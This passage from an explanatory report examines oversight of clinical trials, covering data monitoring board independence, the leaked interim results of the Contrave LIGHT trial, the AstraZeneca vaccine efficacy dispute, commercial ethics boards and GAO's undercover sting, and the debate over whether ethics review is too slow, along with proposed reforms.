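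| Speaking outside | Weak: members sign confidentiality agreements | Fair: members can go to the agency | Good: the board must report suspensions to federal officials | Good: the same duty |

### Choosing and paying a monitoring board

In its 2024 draft, FDA says that members should have no continuing financial relationship with a trial's commercial sponsor or the sponsor's direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving on the board. A cardiologist who advises the heart-tablet company on another drug, or who advises the maker of a rival tablet, would be ineligible.

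The FDA also warns against appointing people with strong views on the treatment, because they may not interpret the results objectively. But it leaves the vetting to the sponsor, so a company could reject a sceptic for having strong views while appointing someone who quietly favours the treatment.

Repeat appointments are harder to judge. A member who hopes to serve on a company's next board has some reason not to annoy it, even without any other financial tie. If someone served the same sponsor several years ago on a trial of a different product, CTTI considers the connection minor and disclosure sufficient. The FDA wants charters to explain how the sponsor will identify members who also sit on boards for related or competing products. Neither limits how often a sponsor can reappoint someone.

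Drug companies think the draft is already too strict. Hayes (2024), in *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees*, reports that the trade association PhRMA asked for more flexibility because boards have multiplied and few people are qualified to serve. Samsung Bioepis, a South Korean drug maker, made a similar point about rare diseases and argued that disclosure can deal with some conflicts. The FDA accepts that a very strict definition of independence would exclude many of the most knowledgeable researchers. The shortage is a better argument for flexibility in rare diseases than in heart disease, which has far more specialists. CTTI suggests that boards include people who have never served before, which would gradually increase the number of qualified members.

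The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation wanted the FDA to recommend, as it had in 2006, that boards include patients or their close relatives. Patients might depend less on work from companies than medical experts do, but many would badly want a new treatment to succeed.

### Information, dismissal and silence

A monitoring board has better information than any other outside body, but it depends on the statistician who prepares its reports. Under CTTI's model charter, the sponsor selects both the board and the statistical centre. CTTI wants the centre to receive data on a regular schedule, not only before meetings, so that the board depends less on what the sponsor chooses to send.

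PhRMA told the FDA that an independent statistician may be unnecessary in early trials, where the sponsor's own team often needs to follow the data. Companies also found one passage of the draft confusing because it can be read as barring a monitoring board from seeing efficacy results if the board also handles safety reports. Regeneron and AdvaMed rightly objected to this passage.

Under the FDA's draft, a sponsor could still remove members or disband the board, but the draft asks that the charter set out a procedure for doing so, including how the sponsor will tell the FDA its reasons. That would make it harder to get rid of a troublesome board quietly.

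Patients might also sue members over a trial that continued too long, or a company might sue over one that stopped too soon. An indemnity clause in a member's contract commits the sponsor to paying the member's legal costs and any damages, within the contract's limits. Without one, a doctor could lose far more than they earn from a few meetings. The FDA's minimum list of charter contents does not include an indemnity. Even a generous clause may not help when the sponsor itself goes to court, as Xytis did in the BRAIN trial.

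Board members usually have little freedom to speak. CTTI advises them not to discuss the trial outside meetings. It also says the board and the sponsor should agree in advance on how the board may contact regulators, which should rarely be necessary. If the charter provides no such route, the board may have to ask for help from the company it is worried about.

### The LIGHT trial

Contrave is a weight-loss pill that combines two older drugs, naltrexone and bupropion. In early trials it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, so the FDA required its developer, Orexigen, to check whether it caused heart attacks and strokes. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Overweight and Obese* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting trial, LIGHT, which assigned 8,910 patients to Contrave or a placebo.

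The monitoring board would check whether the drug might double the risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death once about a quarter of the expected events had occurred. If the data ruled that out, Orexigen could use them to seek approval. The trial would then continue for several years to see whether the data also ruled out a 40% increase. The board, the steering committee and Orexigen agreed that only a small team preparing the application would see the interim results.

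The board handed over the results in November 2013. Fifty-nine patients on placebo had suffered one of these events, against 35 on Contrave, an apparent 41% reduction in risk. The z-score was about 2.5, while an O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have required more than 4 at that stage. The trial had no planned test for benefit until half the events had occurred.

Orexigen's chief executive was among those who saw the interim results of LIGHT, the company's trial of its drug Contrave, according to Evidence-Based Diabetes Management's *From Contrave Saga, Renewed Faith in Trials Built on Trust* (2015). By the time the FDA approved Contrave in September 2014, the company had shared the results with more than 100 people. The FDA decided that it could no longer rely on LIGHT and required a second trial, but did not say so publicly at the time.

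In March 2015 Orexigen disclosed the figures in a securities filing about a new patent on Contrave's possible use to protect the heart. The company's share price rose 32% that day (BioCentury, *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial*, 2015). Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the trial, said that neither the monitoring board nor the steering committee had approved the release. He told TCTMD that he and others had pleaded with Orexigen not to release the figures (*Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*, 2016).

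Orexigen argued that it had a duty to its shareholders to secure the patent and obligations to securities regulators. Companies do have such duties, but Orexigen had largely created the conflict by giving the results to executives who answer to shareholders.

The apparent benefit soon disappeared. In the next quarter of the trial's events, 55 occurred in patients on Contrave and 43 in patients on placebo, which brought the totals to 90 and 102. The steering committee voted unanimously in late March to end the trial and publish these figures. For the next six weeks, Orexigen rejected every press release the investigators proposed. On 12 May, Orexigen and its partner, Takeda, announced the end of the trial but gave no new results.

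Minutes later the Cleveland Clinic, Nissen's employer, published the figures in a statement that Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study* (2015) reproduces. Evidence-Based Diabetes Management describes this as a breach of a confidentiality agreement. Orexigen, which did not have the full data set, said it could not responsibly release results without seeing it.

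The monitoring board had done its job, and its chairman, the statistician Thomas Fleming, had helped propose this two-stage design, according to NEJM (2015). But the board had no right to correct the company, and the public learned that the benefit had vanished because a large hospital was willing to break an agreement.

People involved in the trial disagreed about when the damage became irreparable. The FDA thought that telling 100 people was enough to ruin LIGHT, while Nissen thought it could have survived until the figures became public. Darren McGuire, a member of the monitoring board, said the dropout rate had not changed even three months after publication. Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official, and Bruce Psaty argued that the trial could have continued if the researchers had published the halfway results to counter Orexigen's claims.

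Sharfstein also suggested that investigators send interim results to the FDA, bypassing the company. Nissen considered the episode a one-off, because interim results had stayed confidential in about a dozen similar trials. But the existing arrangement relied on a promise of confidentiality, and Sharfstein's proposal would remove the temptation to break it.

Orexigen's shares fell below their level before the March announcement, and a shareholder sued the company and its executives. Orexigen had filed for bankruptcy by the time a federal appeals court ruled in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), so the court did not decide the part of the appeal that concerned the company.

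### The AstraZeneca vaccine trial

AstraZeneca sponsored the American trial of its COVID-19 vaccine but did not choose the monitoring board. The US government helped pay for the trial, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, had convened a single board to monitor several federally supported vaccine trials.

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic COVID-19. The figure came from a planned interim analysis of 141 cases, using data collected up to 17 February. The board had already seen later data, which suggested efficacy between 69% and 74%. It wrote that day to the company, NIAID and the federal agency funding the trial, objecting that the announcement relied on outdated information and could mislead people. NIAID made the board's concern public shortly after midnight.

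AstraZeneca replied that it had reported the planned analysis and that the newer data were consistent with it. On 25 March it published an updated efficacy figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The final journal article reported 74%.

The company's first figure was only a few percentage points too high, and the vaccine plainly worked. The public row may have weakened confidence in the vaccine more than the outdated number would have. But the board had good reason to object, because it knew of less favourable results than those the company chose to announce.

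AstraZeneca's correction began within a day, while in LIGHT the public waited more than two months for one. The AstraZeneca trial's board could write to the government agency that had appointed it, and the agency was free to publish the board's concern. Both disputes were about what a company told the public, so they are weaker evidence of how a sponsor would treat advice to stop a trial.

### University and commercial ethics boards

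Members of a university ethics board often review their colleagues' work. The university earns grants and prestige from research, and may own shares in a company that sponsors it. A commercial ethics board doesn't review its own institution's research, but its owner earns money from reviews and may lose customers if the board is slow or demanding. Some reformers would let investigators choose their board, which could put the same pressure on university boards.

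The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, compared six commercial boards with five others in *Institutional review boards* (2023). Federal rules cover members' own conflicts of interest but do not require boards to manage the conflicts of the organisation they belong to. Ten of the 11 boards had procedures for managing these anyway. Five of the commercial boards kept people from the company's business side off the board, and four of the others excluded people responsible for winning research money. Some experts told GAO that there was no evidence that boards' practices for improving their reviews lead to more ethical decisions.

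The rules for individual members don't always work either. GAO cites a 2015 survey of ethics board members at academic institutions. Among those who reported conflicts, 20% did not always disclose them to the board, down from 45% ten years earlier, and 25% had voted on a study in which they had a conflict.

Commercial boards are only about 2% of American ethics boards, but their share of drug research reviews rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards for the first time. The pandemic may have exaggerated the change in the last two years of that period, because it disrupted research at universities and hospitals. Commercial boards also got more work because companies funded more trials and studies at many sites moved towards using a single board.

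Investors then bought up many of the smaller firms. Two companies owned by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the drug research that commercial boards reviewed in 2021, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in GAO's data. Private equity owners can also have stakes in the companies that sponsor trials, so some commercial boards prevent investors from seeing the protocols under review.

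Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit or speed could make these boards less attentive to harm. *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, goes further than GAO's evidence in saying that the private equity takeover had made conflicts of interest worse. GAO documented the takeover and the experts' concerns but did not measure whether commercial boards protect participants less well than university boards.

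### An undercover test

GAO had already tested commercial boards with a fictitious study. Members of Congress wanted to know whether researchers were shopping for the quickest and cheapest approval, according to BioWorld. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk products. The investigators sent the study to three commercial boards.

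Two boards asked for so much information that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of animal tests that the protocol mentioned but that did not exist. A member of the other later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The third board asked for simpler language in the consent form and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had claimed that the FDA had cleared it for sale, but nobody on the board checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of it. None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

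Kutz did not name the board that approved the study, but The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* identifies it as Coast IRB. The fake product, Adhesiabloc, was based on a real one that the FDA had withdrawn because it harmed patients. On 14 April 2009 the FDA sent Coast a warning letter, and Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* reports that Coast agreed to temporarily stop taking on new studies. Later that month Coast announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

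One of the three boards GAO tested failed, but three boards are too few to give a reliable failure rate. GAO also deliberately picked boards whose initial paperwork looked less demanding than others', and it did not send the study to any university boards. The other two boards did what they were supposed to do, even though they were being paid.

The investigators also created a fake ethics board, whose office was a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it a protocol for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others asked about its services. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the board, which had no qualified members, and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the information was true. The failure was in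 the government's registration process and had little to do with fees.

### The case for paid review

Commercial boards pay their members and staff, and can meet every week or more often. Two in GAO's sample reported taking about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at other institutions took about 18 weeks. The sample is tiny, but many of the experts GAO interviewed also described commercial boards as quicker. University boards rely mostly on volunteers with other jobs. Some also try to improve a study's design as well as judge its ethics, so part of the extra time may be useful.

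Specialisation is another advantage. A firm that reviews many company drug trials learns their common problems and can hire staff experienced in the regulations. One hospital told GAO that it may send later-stage trials to commercial boards and keep studies designed by its own investigators. Boards can also seek accreditation from a private body, AAHRPP, which gives hospitals some outside assurance before they hand over a review.

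Defenders of paid review also argue that a firm must protect its reputation, because hospitals and sponsors won't use a board whose approval nobody trusts. Coast's closure supports this, but Coast lost its reputation only because government investigators ran a sting and Congress publicised the result. Consolidation could strengthen or weaken the incentive to maintain standards. A large firm can better afford to lose a client over a refusal, but hospitals have fewer alternatives if its standards slip.

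The argument from reputation therefore holds only if someone finds the mistakes, but federal inspections are rare. In its 2023 report, GAO found that the health department's research protection office aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year, among about 2,300 boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds a year. GAO recommended that both agencies assess each year whether they were inspecting enough boards.

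According to GAO's updates to *Institutional review boards*, an FDA review completed in May 2024 found that commercial boards reviewed about half of the research the agency regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. Inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times the current number. The FDA instead plans to inspect each commercial board at least once every five years and has set no fixed schedule for the others. In December 2025, the health department's office was still working on its own method of choosing boards to inspect and said staff cuts were slowing the work.

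## Are ethics review boards too cautious and too slow?

Critics accuse commercial boards of approving studies too easily. University boards more often draw complaints from researchers about long delays and demands that protect nobody. For low-risk research, the evidence mostly supports these complaints. But contracts, university offices and federal rules cause much of the delay that researchers blame on boards. The most quoted estimate of lives lost to delay also comes from a single, very unusual trial.

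### How long approval takes

A team studying brain injuries needed permission for the same project at hospitals across Europe. According to *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, approval times ranged from one day in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at a British hospital.

The table compares this project with four other sets of figures. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports a survey of hospitals in many countries, and *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* covers two protocols that many boards reviewed. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* covers an American genomics network, and *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* covers an American study of hospital improvement.

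| Research | Sites with data | Typical time to approval | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| European brain injury project | 58 | 114 days | 1 to 535 days |
| International hospital survey | 45 | 35 days | Middle half: 17 to 66 days |
| Two protocols on vulnerable patients | Not given | 38.5 days | 0 to 139 days |
| US genomics network | Not given | 32 working days | 11 to 90 working days |
| US hospital improvement study | 14 | 14 days (average) | Standard deviation: 6 days |

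In four of the five, the typical wait was under seven weeks. But some cases were very slow, and the genomics figures exclude one protocol that still had no approval after seven months.

Board review is also only part of the time it takes to start a study. In the hospital improvement study, sites took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, 14 to get approval and another 30 to begin, so review took up about a sixth of the total. Boards may also add to the preparation time, if investigators spend weeks anticipating what a board will ask.

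The US health department's plan to speed up American drug trials, *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), claims that ethics approval and contract negotiations can together add up to 13 months before the first patient joins. It does not say how much of this time is due to ethics review, and it describes budget and contract negotiations as a key barrier. A faster board would not help a hospital that is still negotiating fees with a drug company.

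Cost estimates are rougher. Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer who once sat on Stanford's ethics board, wrote *From Oversight to Overkill*, the best-known book against the current system. In a review of the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander puts the cost of running American boards at about $100 million a year, and the cost of the delays and paperwork they impose on studies at about $1.5 billion.

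One of the worst delays on record had little to do with ethics. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to speed up science, interviewed investigators who had waited two and a half years to study a rare disease using stored samples. Their university discouraged them from writing their own application and sent them to an employee who wrote applications for researchers. The first draft took six months, and rounds of contradictory edits followed. An accredited commercial board later said the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and that confirming this would have taken about seven days and cost $1,105.

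### The same protocol, different answers

A review of 52 studies of ethics boards, cited by the Institute for Progress, found that boards varied widely in both speed and judgment even when they reviewed identical protocols. In the genomics network, where the projects differed somewhat from site to site, one site went through 11 revisions and another none.

Some of the disagreement comes from the rules. Robert Klitzman, who directs a bioethics programme at Columbia University, told Undark that boards cannot agree on what counts as minimal risk, even for a simple blood draw. The classification matters a lot to investigators because it helps determine whether a study can get expedited review.

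Boards can also be wrong. Alexander retells the story of Rob Knight, who in 2009 rubbed a cotton swab on one volunteer's skin and then on another's to see how many bacteria moved across. His board worried that the volunteers could catch AIDS. It then wanted the consent form to warn them about smallpox, which had been extinct in the wild since the 1970s. Knight got approval after months of argument.

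Review boards can be consistent. The 14 boards in the hospital improvement study reached similar decisions in similar amounts of time, which the study's coordinators attributed partly to the nature of the study and partly to the materials they had given the boards. When two boards disagree about the same study, at least one has probably made a mistake, but the disagreement does not show whether the stricter or the more lenient board was right.

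### An illustration of the incentives

Suppose that approving a harmful study does society 100 units of harm, blocking a safe one does 10, and a correct decision does none. If the chance that a study is harmful is p, approving it does 100p units of harm on average, while blocking it does 10(1 − p). Blocking is better when 100p is greater than 10(1 − p), so when p is above 10/110, or about 9%.

A board has more reason to worry about approving a harmful study than about blocking a good one. If a participant dies, reporters and federal investigators will ask who approved the study, but patients who die for lack of a treatment never find out that a board blocked the study that would have led to it. Suppose the board therefore counts only 1 of the 10 units lost when it blocks a safe study. It will now block any study with a chance of harm above 1/101, or about 1%.

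In a hypothetical set of 1,000 studies, each with a 5% chance of being harmful, about 50 would do harm and about 950 would be safe. If society loses 100 units for each harmful study approved and 10 for each safe study blocked, it would lose 5,000 units if a board approved them all and 9,500 if a board blocked them all. A cautious board that blocks every study would therefore lose society 4,500 more units than a board that approves every study.

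The same arithmetic shows how a board can be too lenient. A board that depends on fees, or whose university badly wants a grant, might feel only 10 of the 100 units of harm. It would then approve any study with less than a 50% chance of harm. If 1,000 studies each had a 20% chance, approving them would do 20,000 units of harm, compared with 8,000 from blocking them.

| What the board feels | Cost of harm | Cost of blocking a safe study | Blocks when the chance of harm is above |
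|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs in full | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| A tenth of the cost of blocking | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| A tenth of the harm | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| A tenth of each | 10 | 1 | 9% |

A board's decisions depend only on how much weight it gives harm relative to the losses from delay, so a board that gives both too little weight can still decide correctly. The critics therefore need to show that boards neglect the losses from delay more than they neglect harm. Their best evidence is what happened to American universities around 2000.

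### The federal shutdowns

In June 1998 the health department's inspector general reported that boards had too many studies to review and too many conflicts of interest to protect participants reliably. Gary Ellis, who ran the federal office that policed the boards, responded by suspending research at one institution after another. In March 1999 his office halted more than 1,000 studies at veterans' hospitals. In May it stopped all research on people at Duke University Medical Center for four days. According to Alexander, Duke's offences included failing to record whether enough board members had attended each meeting.

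Real failures also gave cause for worry. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and investigators found that nobody had fully told him about the known risks. On 2 June 2001 Ellen Roche died after taking part in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. On 19 July the government suspended all of Johns Hopkins's federally funded research on people.

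In his review, Alexander dates Roche's death at Johns Hopkins to 1998 and presents it as the cause of Ellis's campaign. *AstralCodexTen IRB history error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects him by noting that Ellis had left a year before Roche died and that Greg Koski ordered the Johns Hopkins suspension. Koski was the first director of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which replaced Ellis's office. The correction weakens the story that one death set off the whole crackdown, since several suspensions came before Gelsinger or Roche died.

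One suspension mostly punished people who had broken no rules. Undark describes a geneticist who sent a family history questionnaire to people who had agreed to join a study. One participant's father complained that he had not agreed to share his own genetic information. The government halted that study and more than a thousand others, some of which had little or nothing to do with genetics.

Koski himself later wrote that the suspensions had created "a climate of fear" and had held up research without making participants any safer. Universities hired specialists to make sure their records would pass an inspection. The ethics review staff at Northwestern University grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 by 2007, although some of that growth may reflect an increase in research.

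The sociologist Sarah Babb, whose work the Institute for Progress draws on, argues that boards shifted from protecting participants to protecting their institutions from penalties. This is worse than too much caution about harm, which at least makes a board pay attention to dangerous studies. A university afraid of paperwork violations has a reason to demand the same documents for a questionnaire as for an experimental drug.

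### The Michigan checklist

Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, found that patients in intensive care did better when nurses reminded doctors to follow a short checklist of steps such as washing their hands. He then tested the idea in hospitals across Michigan. The Johns Hopkins ethics board exempted the project from some federal requirements because it used no personal patient data.

In 2007 OHRP disagreed and halted the research. According to Alexander, the office wanted consent from every patient, doctor and nurse, and separate approval from an ethics board at each hospital. Most of the patients were unconscious, and some of the poorer Detroit hospitals had no board. OHRP relented after journalists and politicians took up the case, and the research resumed about six months after the halt. Alexander reports that the checklist saved about 1,500 lives during the project.

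Some details of his account are unreliable. He says the surgeon Atul Gawande's fame from *The Checklist Manifesto* helped rescue the project, but the book did not come out until 2009. He also suggests that the delay killed people, but that depends on whether hospitals stopped using the checklist or only stopped collecting data about it.

Even so, the case shows an oddity in the rules. A hospital doesn't need an ethics board's approval to have nurses remind doctors to wash their hands, but it may need approval to study whether the reminders work. Alexander ran into the same problem when he tried to check whether a questionnaire his hospital already used could identify bipolar disorder. The board insisted that patients sign consent forms in pen, while the ward allowed them only pencils. After the board demanded 27 changes, his team of four doctors gave up, and as far as he knows the hospital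 still uses the questionnaire.

The Michigan case is weaker evidence against ethics boards themselves, because the Johns Hopkins board had taken a sensible view of the risk and the federal office overruled it. In 2002, the same office stopped a trial of fluid treatment for patients on ventilators after the trial had recruited 400 of the 1,000 patients it needed. According to Alexander, a panel of scientists unanimously supported restarting the trial, but the office agreed only after a year and a second panel.

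### Counting the lives lost to delay

In 2011, Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider proposed a way to estimate the deaths caused by slow research, building on two earlier attempts.

The first estimate of lives lost to review delays came from Australia. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1% a year, or 360 people. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken two months. If review delays all progress by two months, the researchers reasoned, a sixth of those 360 lives would be lost, or 60 a year. This assumes that all the improvement comes from research that Australian boards delayed, but some of it may have come from earlier diagnosis or from trials in other countries.

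The second attempt concerned ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,200 heart attack patients in 16 countries. Patients who received both drugs were 42% less likely to die of a heart attack or related causes in the first five weeks. British doctors could ask for consent in a brief conversation. American patients in the middle of a heart attack had to sign a form of about 1,750 words, which the Harvard board had approved. Britain enrolled about 177 patients a month, compared with 12 in the United States.

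The trial took 33.5 months to reach its target. If American hospitals had also enrolled 177 patients a month, it would have finished about eight months sooner. Whitney and Schneider estimated the American deaths from the delay by multiplying four numbers:

deaths = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × increase in use of the drugs

The last term is needed because some doctors used the drugs before the trial and some never adopted them. The table gives the result for low, central and high values of the inputs.

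| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible US patients per month | 19,600 | 19,600 | 19,600 |
| Fall in the death rate (percentage points) | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Months of delay | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Increase in use (percentage points) | 68 | 75 | 79 |
| Deaths | 3,600 | 6,600 | 20,500 |

The high figure assumes that American doctors would have enrolled as many patients per capita as British doctors did. People usually quote a narrower range. City Journal's review of Whitney's book gives 3,600 to 10,000 deaths. Undark attributes the 10,000 figure to Rory Collins, who led the trial, but Collins and his colleagues originally claimed only that the delay had caused at least a few thousand deaths worldwide.

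The arithmetic is sound, but the length of the delay is largely a guess. Whitney and Schneider assume the consent form explains almost the whole gap between British and American enrolment. American cardiologists may have had other reasons not to take part, such as doubts about the drugs, and Whitney and Schneider admit they cannot prove how much of the delay was due to consent. They also assume doctors would have adopted the treatment just as quickly if the results had come out earlier.

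The blame for these deaths belongs partly to federal consent rules and partly to how the Harvard board applied them, not to slow review. Even if the board had approved the same form in a day, patients would still have had to read it during a heart attack. The case is therefore a much stronger argument for shorter forms than for faster meetings.

ISIS-2 is also a poor guide to ordinary research, because few trials find a treatment that saves so many lives from such a common disease. Delaying a trial leads to deaths only when the result changes what doctors do. That can happen when a trial reveals a danger, too. If CAST had started later, more Americans would have kept taking the heart-rhythm drugs that were killing them. Delaying a trial that finds nothing useful wastes time and money but usually causes no deaths.

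Alexander goes much further, estimating with "low confidence" that research delays from ethics review kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year. Based on the central figure for ISIS-2, boards would have to delay between 1.5 and 15 discoveries of that size every year to cause that many deaths. He also counts tens of thousands of deaths from boards blocking trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19 to test vaccines, but he names no board that refused one. His estimate is too speculative to use, though even a small fraction of those deaths would be a serious harm.

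### What the critics and defenders get right

Whitney and Schneider's most persuasive point is that hardly anyone has asked whether ethics review does more good than harm, though regulators normally have to ask this about a rule. The point does not depend on the number of deaths. In a reply to readers on Astral Codex Ten, Whitney called the field "a largely data-free zone". He knows of no board that tracks how many abusive studies it has rejected, or that has let outsiders check whether its changes improved the science.

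Long consent forms are the clearest example of a protection that can backfire. Alexander describes an experiment by Louis Lasagna and Lynn Epstein in which people read a short, medium or long form about a hypothetical drug. Those who read the short form scored twice as high on a comprehension test as those who read the long one. They were also more likely to notice when their medical history made the drug dangerous for them. Even the long form was shorter than the one used in the ISIS-2 trial.

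The law professor Philip Hamburger has a different objection to ethics review, which would hold even if every board were quick and sensible. According to City Journal's summary, he thinks boards in effect act as censors in the social sciences. On this view, an interview is a conversation between adults, and a scholar who needs a committee's permission to ask questions is in much the same position as printers who once needed a licence to publish. The argument is weaker for studies that involve a drug or an operation, and the government has already conceded part of it by exempting many surveys and excluding journalism and oral history.

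Defenders of the boards can accept much of this. Klitzman agrees that consent forms are too long and that university boards are slow, but he blames heavy workloads, poor funding and vague rules. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that even well-meaning researchers used to harm people and damage public trust. He doubts that researchers would write the same protocols if no committee were going to read them. Even if boards kept the counts that Whitney says are missing, those counts would not measure this deterrent effect.

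Trust also affects how fast research moves, because trials need volunteers, and people who suspect that researchers will mislead them may not join. If faster approval led to another abuse like the Tuskegee syphilis study, it could slow research far more than the boards do now.

Some defenders would reject the incentive model's arithmetic. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose work influenced early research ethics, argued that society can survive without faster cures but not without justice, and that "progress is an optional goal". On this view, a researcher cannot make up for wronging one participant by helping a thousand future patients. This is a good reason not to deceive people or experiment on them without consent, but it does not justify making willing patients wait while a committee corrects a form.

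Jake Seliger, who had terminal cancer when he spoke to Undark in 2023, wanted to join trials of treatments that might help him and was frustrated by how slowly they started. The consent form for the trial he eventually joined was 23 pages long. He still thought some system had to judge which treatments were safe and effective, because most patients could not do it themselves.

The burden is also uneven. A scientist who submits a project to a board about once a month told Alexander's readers that no board had ever blocked one or asked for more than trivial changes. A friend in gene therapy told Whitney that boards were no real problem for her company, which has standard procedures that boards accept. The researchers Whitney speaks for have small budgets or none, and often want to try something a board has not seen before. The complaints are accurate about part of the system, but they are a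 poor guide to how boards treat a large company's drug trial.

Slow review can also be careless. Another of Alexander's readers, a clinical researcher, described a hospital whose board took six months longer than most other boards to approve a liver trial. The doctor running the trial there then ignored blood tests that could have revealed liver damage. When the hospital reported this, the board only acknowledged the report.

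### Which reforms would help?

Exempting more low-risk research is the simplest reform. The FDA's final rule *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (December 2023) lets boards waive or shorten consent for trials with no more than minimal risk. It would not have helped ISIS-2, because a clot-dissolving drug carries more than minimal risk. Exemptions also work only if someone applies them promptly. The study of stored samples probably qualified for one but still took two and a half years. Klitzman wants the regulations to define minimal risk so that each board does not have to decide for itself.

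Using a single board for studies at many hospitals would avoid repeated reviews of the same protocol. NIH has required this for most of the multi-site research it funds since January 2018. In INVESTED, an NIH-funded flu vaccine trial, hospitals that accepted the central board's decision got approval in an average of 81 days, versus 121 for the others, according to the Institute for Progress. But some hospitals that had agreed to rely on the central board still did parts of their own review.

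The European brain injury project shows how further local review can cancel out the benefit of a central one. The median wait was 98 days where one approval covered a whole country, and 189 days where hospitals also needed an extensive local review. The ten centres that needed only a local board's approval waited 50 days. These hospitals were in different countries with different rules, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that central boards are always faster.

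FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a single-board requirement for the trials the agency regulates, but the FDA has still not made it final. In June 2026 the health department said only that the FDA was "considering rulemaking", a process that can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026). CTTI's *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026), published in December, still describes the change as potential. Companies can already choose a single board for their trials, so the rule would mainly affect hospitals that insist on using their own boards.

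Some boards also wait for the FDA to clear a trial before they start reading the protocol. Doing both reviews at once would save time without weakening either, although a board might have to review the protocol again if the FDA demanded changes.

Britain already issues ethics and regulatory decisions together, and its new trial regulations came into force in April 2026. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) calls the regulations a significant overhaul, but they are too recent for anyone to know how much time they save.

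The best evidence that Britain can review a trial quickly is RECOVERY, a trial of COVID-19 treatments that enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the protocol. By June its organisers had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. An ethics committee can therefore approve an important trial of treatments for a dangerous disease within days. But RECOVERY had priority over almost everything else, and a committee cannot give every application priority. Reviewing ordinary trials as quickly would require more staff or fewer applications.

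Whitney proposes letting researchers appeal to a dean or chancellor when a board refuses a study. Alexander, who supports most of Whitney's proposals, doubts that a dean would ever use this power, because if anything went wrong the newspapers would report that the dean had overruled the experts. Such an appeal would also give the final decision to someone whose university wants the grant. The British system of sending appeals to a second committee avoids both problems.

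The Institute for Progress proposes letting federally funded researchers choose any registered board, inside or outside their university. The university would have to accept the choice, and researchers would pay for the review from their grants, so they could compare prices. A university that thought the chosen board had approved an unethical study could complain to the government, which would pause the study while it investigated.

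Competition would make boards bear more of the consequences of delay. In the illustration, that would move an overcautious board from a 1% threshold back towards 9%. But researchers could also choose the board that asked the fewest questions, and a board that wanted their business might start to give too little weight to harm as well. The Institute replies that a board with low standards would risk its accreditation, its reputation and its right to operate, but the Coast case showed that this threat works only if someone finds the board's mistakes.

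The proposal's evidence on speed is also thin. Its main comparison is between one commercial board's figures and those of a single veterans' hospital from 2009 to 2011. The Institute dismisses other reforms because the government lacks the capacity to monitor thousands of boards, yet the safeguards it proposes include more inspections and a better-staffed federal office. Inspecting the few large commercial boards would be easier than inspecting every university, but without those inspections, researchers choosing a board could see how fast it was but not what mistakes it made.

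## Is there evidence that ethics review prevents harm?

No study has measured how much harm ethics review boards prevent. For decades researchers have counted boards' members, delays and demands for changes, but they have rarely checked whether participants end up safer or better informed. The existing research therefore cannot establish whether the boards work.

### Why prevented harm is hard to count

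Suppose the heart-tablet board makes the investigators exclude people with kidney disease, and nobody in the trial suffers kidney failure. The board may have saved two patients, but the tablet may never have harmed kidneys, or the FDA might have insisted on the same change. The trial runs only once, so nobody sees what would have happened without the exclusion. The Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), formed in 2018 to study whether boards work, gives this as one reason for the lack of research. AEREO's *The Problem* describes prevented harm as harder to evaluate than harm that occurs is to document.

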